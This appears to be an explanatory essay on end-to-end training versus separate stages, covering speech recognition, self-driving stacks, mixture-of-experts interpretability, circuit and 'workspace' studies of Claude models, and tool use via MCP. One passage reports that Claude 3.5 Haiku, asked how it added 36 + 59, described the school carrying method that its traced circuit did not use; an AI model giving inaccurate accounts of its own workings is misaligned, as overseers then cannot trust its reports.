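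A transcript gives the letters in a recording but not when each one occurs. Deep Speech dealt with this through a method called connectionist temporal classification. The network may output a blank as well as a letter at each time step. A program merges repeated letters and then removes the blanks. With three time steps and a dash for the blank, five outputs spell "hi":

hhi, hii, hi-, h-i, -hi

Training adds up the probabilities of all five and adjusts the weights to raise the total, so nobody has to mark where the "h" ends. A word with a double letter, such as "see", needs a blank between the two e's, or the program would merge them.

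Deep Speech had a word error rate of 16.0 per cent on a standard set of telephone conversations, the best published result at the time. Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken. On the researchers' own noisy recordings, the rate was 19.1 per cent, compared with 30.5 per cent for the best commercial system they tested.

But a separate language model corrected the trained network's plausible misspellings, such as "bostin" for "Boston". Hannun and colleagues trained that model on 220 million phrases, while their speech collections held at most about 3 million utterances. Written text is far more plentiful than transcribed speech, and a separate language model was a convenient way to use the extra text.

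*Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015) used the same approach to recognise both English and Mandarin speech, without a pipeline of hand-designed components for each language.

*State-of-the-art Speech Recognition With Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Chiu, Sainath and colleagues, 2017) reports a more direct comparison, made at Google. The researchers' single network at first got 9.2 per cent of words wrong on voice searches, compared with 6.7 per cent for Google's conventional system. A series of improvements cut the network's error rate to 5.6 per cent. The network took up 0.4 gigabytes, while the conventional system's acoustic, pronunciation and language models together took up 7.2 gigabytes.

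Those sizes leave out an 80-gigabyte language model that both systems used to recheck their best candidates. Without it, the new network's error rate rose only to 5.8 per cent, still lower than the conventional system's rate with the large model. However, separate training was still useful. A month later, *Exploring Architectures, Data and Units For Streaming End-to-End Speech Recognition with RNN-Transducer* (Rao, Sak and Prabhavalkar, 2018) described another Google network that roughly matched a conventional system. The researchers had trained one part of it on sound and another partly on text before training the whole network together.

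In 2019 Google put an end-to-end recogniser on its Pixel 4 phone. Prabhavalkar and colleagues report that one network transcribed speech as it arrived and a second rescored the results. Another mechanism, which was critical for accuracy on varied requests, favoured words that were likely in the context. By 2023 the best published error rates on one standard test of telephone speech were 5.4 per cent for an end-to-end system and 6.6 per cent for an older type of system, though commercial use still lagged behind research.

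### Why joint training helped

One common explanation is that errors compound. Suppose there are n stages, each right with probability p, and their errors are independent. If the final answer is right only when every stage is right, its chance of being right is pⁿ. With five stages that are each right 95 per cent of the time, the final answer is right about 77 per cent of the time (0.95⁵).

| Accuracy of each stage | 3 stages | 5 stages | 10 stages |
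|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% |

The assumption that the stages fail independently matters less here than one might expect. If the five stages in the example all fail on the same difficult recordings, the overall success rate is 95 per cent, and if their failures never coincide it is 75 per cent. The assumption that later stages can't repair earlier mistakes is more doubtful.

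Hearsay-II is a counterexample. Its first pass over the sound found only about 75 per cent of the spoken words, and the test sentences averaged seven words. If every word had to be found at that stage, and the misses were independent, only 0.75⁷, or 13 per cent, of the sentences could have come out right. The finished system got 81 per cent right word for word, because later sources predicted missing words and checked them against the sound. The three-model design also kept many candidates and combined all the scores before choosing. Compounding is a serious problem mainly where each stage passes on only one answer.

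A second explanation fits speech better. Engineers who build stages separately have to give each one its own target, and improving on that target may not improve the final result. An acoustic model trained to label every slice of sound gains as much from fixing an error that changes no word as from fixing one that turns "can't" into "can". With end-to-end training, engineers can measure the error in the transcript and calculate how each weight contributed to it.

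Chiu and colleagues provide some evidence for this. Just before the last stage of training, their network had an error rate of 6.7 per cent, the same as the conventional system. In the last stage, they trained it to reduce the expected number of wrong words, instead of only to predict each next piece of text, and the rate fell to 5.8 per cent. The conventional system had also had some training on whole sequences, but that training could not adjust its dictionary and language model.

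These comparisons change several things at once, including the type and size of the network, so they don't isolate the effect of joint training. Prabhavalkar and colleagues think it remains unclear whether separating the acoustic and language models reduces accuracy, because a separate language model can learn from text without recordings. End-to-end systems also do less well where transcribed speech is scarce, and they recognise rare words poorly. A hand-made dictionary can help with a language that has few recordings, but its mistakes may reduce accuracy once there are enough recordings.

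### The bitter lesson

The computer scientist Richard Sutton drew a much broader conclusion in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", arguing that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In his account, researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first. Later, progress stalls, and a method that relies on search or learning overtakes the program as computers become cheaper. His examples are chess, Go, speech and vision.

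Sutton describes the ARPA contest of the 1970s as a victory for statistical methods, which used much more computation, over methods based on human knowledge. The 1976 results fit this description poorly. Harpy had the same handwritten grammar as Hearsay-II and better handwritten rules about sounds, and it used a third as much computation per second of speech. According to Reddy, Harpy took its integrated network from Dragon, an earlier and more statistical system, but left out Dragon's transition probabilities. Harpy still supports Sutton's emphasis on search, because it could consider more alternatives. But the later change from hand-built dictionaries to networks trained on thousands of hours of speech is much better evidence for his view.

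The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied the same month in "A Better Lesson". He pointed out that people also design the structure of successful networks. Image-recognition networks, for example, often apply the same weights at every position in a picture because their designers know that a cat is still a cat wherever it appears. In his view, human ingenuity had moved to another part of the work. Speech researchers can similarly build in the fact that words appear in a transcript in the order the speaker said them, or let a network learn this from examples.

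Sutton could answer that such assumptions are few and general compared with a pronunciation dictionary. He would have more trouble answering an engineer with a fixed budget and a deadline. His lesson is about which methods work best after years of cheaper computation, and it gives little guidance about a language with fifty hours of recordings or a product that has to work next year. I think the engineer's objection is the best reply to Sutton, because it is consistent with his history and still allows for built-in knowledge.

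His essay also argues against hand-coded knowledge, which is different from arguing against having many parts. Engineers can train several networks separately on large amounts of data, and a single trained network can develop specialised parts.

### Voice systems in 2025 and 2026

Voice assistants can use an even longer chain, in which one model turns speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and a third model reads it aloud. By 2025 developers could replace this chain with a speech-to-speech model, which takes in sound and produces sound directly.

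Both designs remain in use. OpenAI's *Voice agents*, a guide for developers, offers them alongside a newer one called GPT-Live. In GPT-Live, a voice model listens and speaks in a continuous conversation, in which both sides can talk at once, while a separate system handles the main task. Developers can choose that system independently and can keep a text-based one they have already built.

A single voice model suits conversation. For direct speech-to-speech systems, OpenAI emphasises replies that start quickly, natural turn-taking and letting the user interrupt. In a chain of separate stages, the delays tend to add up, although developers can reduce this by starting one stage before the previous one finishes. A chain also loses anything the transcript omits. For example, "fine" can express agreement or annoyance depending on the tone of voice, but the language model may receive only the word.

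The transcript is also the main reason to choose a chain. OpenAI's *Voice agents* recommends chaining for customer support and for tasks that need many approvals, where a company may want a lasting record and fixed rules between the stages. A bank, for instance, could check a written reply against its policies before the customer hears it. It could also replace the voice without changing the reasoning. The bank may therefore be better off with a chain, even if a single network would hold a better conversation.

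### Perception, prediction and planning

The traditional design for a self-driving car is also a chain. Perception software turns data from cameras and other sensors into a list of objects, each with a type, position and speed. Prediction software estimates where each object will go. Planning software chooses a path for the car, and a controller converts the path into steering, braking and acceleration.

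A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows both a weakness and a strength of this arrangement. An Uber test car struck Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and then as a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it did not recognise in time that she was moving in front of the car. The Board named the human operator's failure to watch the road as the immediate cause.

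The car had information that could have helped, but it was lost between two stages. Joint training might have avoided this, because it can teach one part of a network to keep whatever the next part needs. But the investigators could reconstruct the failure only because the software recorded its classifications and predictions. Finding the cause from images and steering commands alone would have been much harder.

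### What Tesla, Waymo and Nvidia say

Tesla has gone furthest in public towards a single network. In the release notes for version 12 of its driving software, which reached customers widely in 2024, Tesla said that an end-to-end network had replaced more than 300,000 lines of handwritten code for city streets. In October 2025 Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, explained why in a post based on a conference talk. The network takes in camera images and other data and produces steering and acceleration, and training adjusts the whole network at once.

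Elluswamy argued that the boundary between perception and planning is hard to define. In one of his examples, chickens were trying to cross the road and geese were just standing in it. A car should wait for the chickens and drive around the geese, but a list of objects labelled "bird" would not show the difference. He also cited the bitter lesson. Even so, Tesla's network can produce intermediate outputs that people can inspect, such as a three-dimensional map of occupied space and an explanation in words.

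Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, rejects both a purely modular design and a purely end-to-end one. "Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving" (December 2025) describes the company's model, which has three main parts. The first combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) for quick reactions. The second is a vision-language model for unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle ahead. The third uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and to generate paths for the car.

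These parts pass each other learned numerical codes, so training can adjust them together. They also pass explicit descriptions of objects and roads. Waymo uses the descriptions to test the system in simulation and to check its decisions on the road, where a separate layer verifies the model's proposed paths.

Nvidia described another arrangement in January 2026, for its driver-assistance system in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. An end-to-end network does most of the driving, while a second system, built from specialised stages in the traditional way, runs beside it as a safeguard. Those stages now serve mainly to limit what the trained network can do.

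None of these accounts includes a like-for-like comparison with separately trained stages. Public research helps less than it might seem to, because many studies score a planned path by how closely it matches what a human driver did in a recording. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai et al., 2023) tested a small network that was given only the car's own recent motion and a command such as "turn left". The network had no view of the road, yet it scored about as well as leading systems, because a car usually keeps moving much as it was. The case for joint training in driving is plausible, but the published evidence is weaker than it is for speech.

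### Why some stages stay separate

A speech recogniser that gets one word in twenty wrong can be useful, and its developers can count its mistakes in an afternoon. Fatal crashes are too rare to count this way. In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. If deaths occur at a rate of r per mile, the chance of none in m miles is about e⁻ʳᵐ. For 95 per cent confidence, this chance must fall to 0.05, so m must be about 3/r. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles.

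A large fleet can cover that distance. Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles without a human driver in 2025. But the software changes many times while the cars cover it, and retraining one joint network can alter any part of its behaviour. With separate stages, engineers can improve the planner and know that perception still produces the same list of objects from the same images. They still have to test the combination, but they don't have to retest every part from scratch.

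Separate stages also help engineers locate faults. If a car brakes too late for a pedestrian, they can see whether she was missing from the list of objects, whether the software wrongly predicted that she would wait, or whether it planned a path too close to her. They can then run thousands of variations of the scene through the planner alone, without simulating realistic camera images.

Intermediate outputs from a joint network provide only some of this. A network can display the pedestrian correctly on one output while the part that steers makes little use of that information, so the display proves only that the information was in the network. In a traditional stack, the planner receives nothing except the list, so its decisions are based on the list.

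A check that runs during driving can be much simpler than the system it checks. Choosing a good path through traffic is difficult, but calculating whether a given path runs into a known object takes only geometry. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology, has proposed a design with three components. A primary system plans a path, a guardian checks whether it is safe, and a fallback supplies another path if the guardian rejects the first.

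This arrangement fails only if at least two of the three components are wrong. If each is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of failure is 3p² − 2p³. When p is 1 in 1,000, that is about 3 in a million. The two extra components therefore make failure more than 300 times less likely than with a single component, whereas extra components in a chain add opportunities for error.

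Independence matters here because three components that share cameras and a perception network may all miss the same pedestrian, which would leave the risk close to 1 in 1,000. A company that wants a useful check therefore has to keep the checker's sensors, training or method separate, even if joining the checker to the driving network would make the car drive more smoothly.

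## Specialised parts inside a language model

End-to-end training replaces several programs with one network, but that network may still contain specialised parts. Some developers divide part of the network into blocks and let training determine what each block does. Training can also produce specialised parts that nobody planned.

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a list of several thousand numbers. Each layer reads the list and adds its results to it, and the model uses the final list to predict the next token. A layer usually has two components. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward network processes each token separately.

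### How a mixture of experts works

In an ordinary language model, every token goes through the whole feed-forward network. A mixture of experts has many feed-forward networks side by side, called experts, and a small network called a router that picks a few of them for each token. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, give the standard formula for the layer's output:

y = Σ gᵢ(x) × Eᵢ(x), added up over the chosen experts only

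Here x is the token's list of numbers, Eᵢ(x) is expert i's output, and gᵢ(x) is the share the router gives that expert. To find the shares, the router multiplies x by its own weights to get a score for each expert. It then raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so that the shares add up to one.

Suppose a tiny model has four experts and uses two per token, and the token's list is just (1, 2):

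| Expert | Router's weights | Score | Share | Expert's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1) | 2 | 0.644 | (3, −1) |
| B | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.237 | (1, 4) |
| C | (2, −1) | 0 | 0.087 | not calculated |
| D | (1, −1) | −1 | 0.032 | not calculated |

A and B have the highest scores, so the layer's output is 0.644 × (3, −1) + 0.237 × (1, 4), or about (2.17, 0.30). The model adds this to the token's list, which becomes (3.17, 2.30), and passes the list to the next layer, which has its own router and experts. Some models rescale the chosen experts' shares to add up to one.

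The model avoids the calculations that C and D would have required. Mistral, a French AI company, gives its Small 4 model 128 experts and uses four of them for each token, or about 3 per cent. The model has 119 billion parameters (values set during training, nearly all of them weights) and uses 6 billion per token, or 5 per cent. The share of parameters is larger than the share of experts because attention and some other components run for every token. The company's largest model, Large 4, has about one trillion parameters and uses some 49 billion at a time, according to Gerke's *Large 4*, a 2026 report for the German technology site Hardwareluxx. It therefore needs the memory of a trillion-parameter model but does much less calculation per token than one that uses all its parameters.

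Training sets the router's weights along with the rest of the model's. Without correction, the router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, and the others learn little. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use, so a model's use of all its experts is not evidence that they divide the work sensibly.

Engineers named these blocks "experts", but the name is not evidence of what each block does. The formula does not assign medicine to one expert and French to another. The model would save just as much calculation if the experts divided the tokens in a way no person could describe.

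### What the experts specialise in

*Mixtral of Experts* (2024) reports an early test of whether experts specialise by topic. Mixtral, a Mistral model, had eight experts in each of its 32 layers, and a router in each layer sent every token to two of them. Its developers gave it text from different fields and counted how often each expert was used. They were surprised to find no obvious pattern by topic. Only a collection of mathematics problems had a slightly different distribution. The form of the text had more effect on the routing. Indentation in program code always went to the same experts, particularly in the first and last layers, and neighbouring tokens often went to the same expert.

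Counting how often the router chooses each expert can miss differences in how much the experts affect the result. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) measured those effects in the same model, Mixtral, by switching off many combinations of its 256 experts and crediting each expert with its average effect on arithmetic, identifying languages and naming capital cities. It found some experts that were specific to particular languages.

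The share of experts that favour one language also varies between mixture-of-experts models. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compares how heavily routers use each expert for Hebrew and for English. In a model from Alibaba's Qwen family, 56.2 per cent of experts had a measurable preference for one of the two languages, compared with about a quarter in one of Nvidia's Nemotron models. Both figures depend on the threshold the researchers chose for counting a preference, which was the same for both models.

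Other researchers have looked for narrower jobs than "Hebrew" or "mathematics". *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found that the roles of the experts it examined loosely followed their position in the model. Some experts in early layers joined fragments of words, such as a stem and its suffix. Experts in middle layers handled grammar, deeper ones supplied subject knowledge, and some in the last layers enforced formatting rules.

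Lasy and colleagues tested directly whether each expert has a single subject. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few items, called features, from a long list. One feature might be active whenever the text mentions a disease. For each expert in one layer of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, they found the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it. They also sorted features into about 50 groups by meaning.

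The researchers reasoned that if an expert had only one subject, its 20 features should all fall into one group. On average, they fell into 11.3 groups, compared with about 16.6 for 20 features picked at random. The experts are therefore more coherent than chance but far from having one subject each. Predicting a single group seems too strict, since a purely medical expert might have features in separate groups for anatomy and for diseases. The comparison with chance is more informative, but even by that measure the typical expert has a very mixed set of jobs.

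Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons for the mixture. Unrelated subjects rarely come up together, so one expert can handle both with little risk of confusing them. The penalty for uneven use may also contribute by pushing the router, when a batch of training text covers only a few subjects, to spread those subjects over all the experts.

An expert that does a mix of jobs can still be described. Lasy and colleagues wrote descriptions that combined each expert's features, and another language model used them to predict the router's choices with a score of 0.49. Descriptions based on which tokens went to each expert scored 0.30.

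*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these findings by looking at the individual units inside the experts. Units that matter for a particular subject are concentrated in a few experts, and routers tend to select those experts for that subject. But the same units often matter for other subjects too, so whole experts do not divide clearly by subject. During early training, importance shifted among the units inside the experts while the pattern across whole experts changed little. The boundaries between experts are partly a design choice by engineers, and specialisation need not follow them.

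### What happens when researchers remove experts

A part may be active during a task without contributing to it, so removing the part is a better test than observing it. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) tested models on the same factual questions in many languages. A model may answer a question correctly in English but get it wrong in another language. The study compared the experts active in the two cases to identify those that seemed to hold the fact, then switched them off.

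The model often could no longer give the answer, though this was far from always the case. Switching off the same number of experts at random also did some harm. Removing experts that the researchers had picked out for a different question spoiled answers only 2 to 3 per cent more often than random removal did. The chosen experts were therefore important to their own question but not to every question.

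Removal was much less effective for facts that the model knew in more than 80 per cent of the languages. The researchers tentatively suggest that such knowledge is more robust, perhaps because the model stores it in several places. If so, removing one part may understate its role, because another part can do the same job.

Some experts contribute very little. *MoE Lens* (2026) finds that the models it covers rely mainly on a small set of experts, and proposes removing others to save computation. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* reports that a method that cut units from inside the experts, keeping one shared set of units for all subjects, was competitive with methods that removed whole experts. That result would be surprising if each expert were a self-contained specialist.

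### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers

Researchers have also found specialised parts in networks without relying on divisions that engineers built in. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They approximated its feed-forward networks with features that are easier to interpret, then traced which features increased or reduced the activity of others. A group of features linked in this way is called a circuit.

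One of their examples was 36 + 59. At school, children add 6 and 9, write down 5, carry the 1 and then add the tens. The circuit in Haiku worked differently:

1. Some features responded to the approximate size of each number, and others to its last digit.
2. One path combined the approximate sizes and indicated a sum of about 92.
3. Another path had features for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. These indicated a sum that ends in 5.
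4. Later features combined the two results. The number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

Neither path could have produced the answer alone, because the first gives only a range and the second gives only the last digit, 5. Lindsey and colleagues compare the features for last digits to a lookup table, like the addition table children memorise. The same features were active in text that didn't look like arithmetic, for example when the model had to work out the year of a journal from its volume number. The model could reuse features it had learned in training, as Arthur and Polak's program reused its finished circuits.

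When the researchers asked Haiku how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the 1. It had presumably learned that explanation from text written by people. A language model's account of how it works is therefore poor evidence about its parts.

The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, by their own estimate. It takes the pattern of attention as given, so it can show what information moved from an earlier token to a later one but not why the model attended to the earlier one. The features also leave out some of the original network's activity. Lindsey and colleagues checked many of their circuits by suppressing or strengthening features in the original model, which is good evidence that those features mattered but doesn't prove that the diagram contains everything that mattered.

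### Units selective for language

Neuroscientists find the language areas of a person's brain by scanning for places that respond more strongly when the person reads sentences than when they read lists of made-up words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, used the same procedure on 18 language models to select the small fraction of units with the largest difference in response. When they set the outputs of these units to zero, the models did far worse on language tests. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen units did much less damage.

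This result is striking because nobody designed the training to set aside units for language. But the test alone can't show that the units do nothing else. Almost every task for a language model is given in words, so damaging its language ability could also ruin its arithmetic. To separate two abilities, researchers need to find one set of units whose removal harms the first ability much more than the second, and another set whose removal has the opposite effect.

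*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) applies the procedure to mathematics and to working out what other people think, in 11 language models and five models that also handle images. Removing the units that responded most strongly sometimes did less damage than removing those that responded least. The units selected for mathematics often mattered more to the social tasks than those selected for the social tasks themselves. How strongly a unit responds to a task is evidently an unreliable guide to whether the model needs it for that task.

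The procedure has worked better within grammar. English verbs agree with their subjects ("the dogs bark"), and words such as "this" and "these" agree with their nouns. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) finds that models use shared units for such rules. That suggests a part with a fairly general grammatical function, but it also means that nobody could remove one rule without affecting the others.

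### Why one unit can have several jobs

A network can represent more features than it has units, which is called superposition. As a result, researchers usually don't find one unit for each feature.

Suppose a network has two units and must represent three features: a disease, a chess move and a line of poetry. It can give each feature a direction in the plane, with 120 degrees between them:

| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
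|---|---|---|
| Disease | 1 | 0 |
| Chess move | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Line of poetry | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later layer can read off a feature by multiplying the units' values by that feature's row and adding the results. If only the disease is present, the units' values are (1, 0), so the reading is 1 for disease and −0.5 for each of the other two features. If the next layer ignores negative readings, it correctly identifies the disease as the only feature present.

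If the text mentions a disease and a chess move together, the values add up to (0.5, 0.87), and each feature has a reading of about 0.5, half what it should be. This slight confusion matters little if the combination is rare. Lasy and colleagues give the same explanation for experts that serve unrelated subjects.

No unit in this example represents only one feature. Removing unit 1 to get rid of the disease feature would also disturb the features for chess and poetry. Sparse autoencoders are meant to recover the separate features, but researchers choose how many features to allow and how many can be active at once. Those choices partly determine which features they find, so the number they find is not a count of the network's parts.

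### A shared workspace

If a model contains many circuits, they may need some way to share results. In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described a possible mechanism in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of the brain in which many specialised processes work separately and a small amount of information becomes available to all of them. The theory also concerns consciousness, but Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether a language model has experiences.

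They looked for internal activity that a model could put into words. For each layer, they measured how a small change in a token's list of numbers would change the list at the final layer, for that token and those after it. They averaged the results over 1,000 pieces of text:

J = average of (change in final list ÷ change in list at this layer)

J is a matrix, a table of numbers that converts one list of numbers into another. Multiplying a list from the middle of the model by J and then applying the model's usual output step gives a ranking of words. J also gives every word in the model's vocabulary a direction, the pattern of activity that makes the word more likely in general. The researchers defined the workspace as the part of the activity that a few of these directions can account for. Most of their tests used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

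In one prompt, the researchers asked the model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" ranked highly in the middle layers, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with an unstated middle step, these swaps produced the matching new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

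The directions might simply have been one of many equally good ways to change the answer. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues obtained a separate measurement of each unstated concept and split it into a part inside the workspace and a part outside. The inside part was much smaller, typically 10 to 15 per cent of the variation. They then exchanged concepts in 90 prompts:

| What the researchers exchanged | Prompts where the answer changed to match |
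|---|---|
| The directions for the words | 60% |
| The part inside the workspace | 61% |
| The part outside | 28% |
| The part outside, while holding the workspace fixed | 6% |

The last row is the most persuasive. Most of the outside part's effect disappeared when it couldn't alter the workspace.

A workspace should also serve many circuits at once. Exchanging "France" for "China" in the same way changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. In 192 tests with countries, months, animals and numbers, the exchange worked 76 times, and 101 times at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. The circuits seem to share a common format for results, although many exchanges failed.

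Intermediate results of longer calculations also appeared in it. Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the larger model Opus 4.5 answered 49. The intermediate results 21 and then 42 rose to the top of the ranking at successively later layers, followed by the final answer.

### What a model can do without the workspace

Much of what the model does doesn't depend on these directions. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one while the model read the question that followed. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The same information was available for both tasks, but the model used the copy in the workspace only for the first.

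The researchers also removed the ten most active directions for each token across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify the sentiment of a text and pick out an answer from a passage. Its score on questions with an unstated middle step fell to nearly zero when the band was widest, and it became much worse at summarising, translating and writing sonnets. Its performance on school mathematics problems dropped less if it could write out its working, presumably because it could then read the intermediate results in its own text.

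Gurnee and colleagues describe the tasks that survived as mostly "automatic" and the others as "flexible", but admit that they can't predict which kind an unfamiliar task will be. They suggest that one could define an automatic task as one that doesn't need the workspace, but the distinction would then be true by definition and not a discovery about the model.

The workspace is small, with typically about 25 directions active at once, and these never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the model's activity. Unless researchers extend it, the method can only find concepts that have a one-token name. It finds almost nothing in the first third of the layers, either because nothing of this kind happens there or because the method can't detect it. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models, though Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an independent explanation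 of the method, reproduces a small example on an open model.

The theory of the brain has specialised processors as well as a workspace, but Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence of "clearly encapsulated modules" in the model outside its workspace. For specialised parts, this is the main gap in the comparison with the brain. They did find attention components that help to carry the workspace's contents from one token to another. Removing the top 1 per cent of these cut how often the model could report an idea the researchers planted in it from 54 to 9 per cent. The model's prediction of the next token changed at only 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent when they removed other components at random. These components have an identifiable job, but they are scattered over several layers, and the researchers had to choose a cutoff for which ones to count.

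### Why these parts are not modules

The list of numbers that passes through a language model resembles Hearsay-II's blackboard, since every layer can read what earlier layers wrote there. But people decided what each blackboard entry meant, so a programmer could write a new knowledge source to match. In a language model, training simultaneously determines what the numbers mean and how every part that uses them behaves, and further training can change both. The workspace comes closest to a common format, but even there the exchanges often failed.

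This makes the parts hard to replace. Expert 17 from one model would usually be useless in another, because the same numbers would represent different things in each. Even moving it to another layer of the same model would probably fail. Anyone could write a substitute for left-pad from a description of what it was supposed to do, but nobody has such a description for an expert with 11 groups of features. Developers can sometimes remove an expert and lose little, which shows that the model has spare capacity but not that they could replace the expert with a better one.

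Simon's idea of near-decomposability fits somewhat better, because it requires only that interactions between parts be weaker than those within them. Some circuits may meet that condition on some tasks. But features overlap, which makes it difficult to say where one part ends, and a link that rarely matters may become important when two unrelated subjects appear in the same sentence.

Developers can train a model to have a clearer division of labour between its parts. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2026), AlKhamissi and colleagues divided the layers of an existing model into four blocks and trained them in stages for jobs such as language, logic and social reasoning. Removing a block then did the most harm to the tasks that block was trained for. However, people had chosen the jobs, and each block still had to learn to work with its particular neighbours.

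In most models, a developer who wants better arithmetic can't replace the circuit that adds 6 and 9 with an improved one. It is easier to train the whole model further or connect it to a calculator.

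## Language models with tools and surrounding programs

A calculator can give a language model exact arithmetic without any change to the model's weights. The model produces only text, so a surrounding program, called a harness, has to read that text, run the calculator and pass back the answer. The harness also chooses the model's input for each run, and that choice can affect the results as much as any tool.

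### One tool call, step by step

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reproduces the instructions that one harness gives to models taking a very hard mathematics test. The model has two tools, one that runs programs in the Python language and one that submits an answer. Suppose it needs to multiply 7,919 by 104,729:

1. The harness puts the problem and a description of each tool into the model's input.
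2. The model writes a request to use the Python tool, with the program `print(7919 * 104729)`.
3. The harness recognises the request, stops the model and runs the program.
4. The program prints 829348951, and the harness adds this to the conversation as text.
5. The harness runs the model again on the longer conversation. The model can then write another request or submit its answer.

The request in step 2 is a tool call. The model receives only what the program prints, so if it leaves out `print`, the computer does the multiplication but the model gets no result. Calls don't share values, so the model has to repeat any earlier ones it needs. The harness requires an answer after 660,000 tokens and ends the conversation at a million. The model and Python exchange text, as Unix commands do, so Python's designers didn't have to plan for language models.

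### A shared interface for tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024, is a shared interface between AI applications and services such as calendars and databases. Without a shared interface, programmers who want ten applications to work with 50 services must write a separate connection for every pair, or 500 in total. With one, each application and each service needs only one connection, or 60 in total.

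A program called an MCP server presents a service's functions in a standard form. Clubic's *Le MCP, c'est quoi*, a French guide, uses a calendar as an example. The server lists actions, such as looking up an appointment or creating a meeting, and the details each one needs. The application passes this list to the model. If the model outputs a request to create a meeting, the application forwards it to the server, which creates the meeting through the calendar's own software. The application then adds the result to the model's input.

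MCP was originally meant for one application talking to a server on the same computer over a lasting connection (Jaiswal, 2026, *MCP 2026-07-28*). This worked badly for large services, because every request had to reach the machine that stored the conversation. Since a revision in July 2026, each request has carried everything the server needs, so any of several machines can answer it.

Downloads of the main MCP software kits had reached nearly 500 million a month by July 2026, according to @IT's *「MCPはもう特別な存在ではない」*, a Japanese introduction to the protocol. By November, Anthropic was reporting more than 700 million a month, and over 10,000 connectors for its Claude models. Automatic systems often download the same kit repeatedly, so download counts are a poor measure of how many people use MCP. Pinterest estimates that its staff save about 7,000 hours a month through some 66,000 tool calls,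 or a little over six minutes per call.

The protocol standardises the form of a request but not what the tools do. Two calendars may offer different functions, and a short description of a tool often doesn't explain how to use it for a particular job. @IT's *MCPサーバがスキルも提供する「Skills over MCP」* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic began a public test of an extension that lets servers supply this guidance along with their tools. A programmer can still replace a calendar server without retraining the model, so the server is a module in a way that an expert inside a network is not.

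### What specialised tools add

Claude 3.5 Haiku added two numbers by combining an approximate sum with a last digit, while Python's whole-number arithmetic is exact at any length that fits in memory. Other programs specialise in harder calculations. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn et al., 2026) describes how a Google system turned a problem about geometric tilings into a long list of true-or-false conditions. A program called a SAT solver then searched for values that satisfied them all. Two Gemini models without this set-up tried to solve the problem by theory alone, which was much harder.

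A search tool supplies information missing from the weights, including anything published after training ended. It can also supply exact wording. On another problem, the Google system looked up the precise statement of a theorem and checked that its conditions applied. The other models used more general theorems and couldn't match them properly to the problem.

Lean is a programming language for mathematical proofs. A person or a model writes the proof in Lean, and a checking program tests whether every step follows from the rules. If a step fails, the harness can return the error message to the model so that it can try again. A Lean proof can show that n² + n is even for every whole number, whereas a Python calculation could only confirm it for a finite set, such as the first million. Somebody still has to check that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, and much of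 modern mathematics is not yet available in Lean.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* gives scores for four models with and without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult academic questions:

| Model | No tools | With search and code | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Deep Think | 48.4% | 53.4% | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.0% | 53.1% | 13.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.5% | 45.8% | 8.3 |
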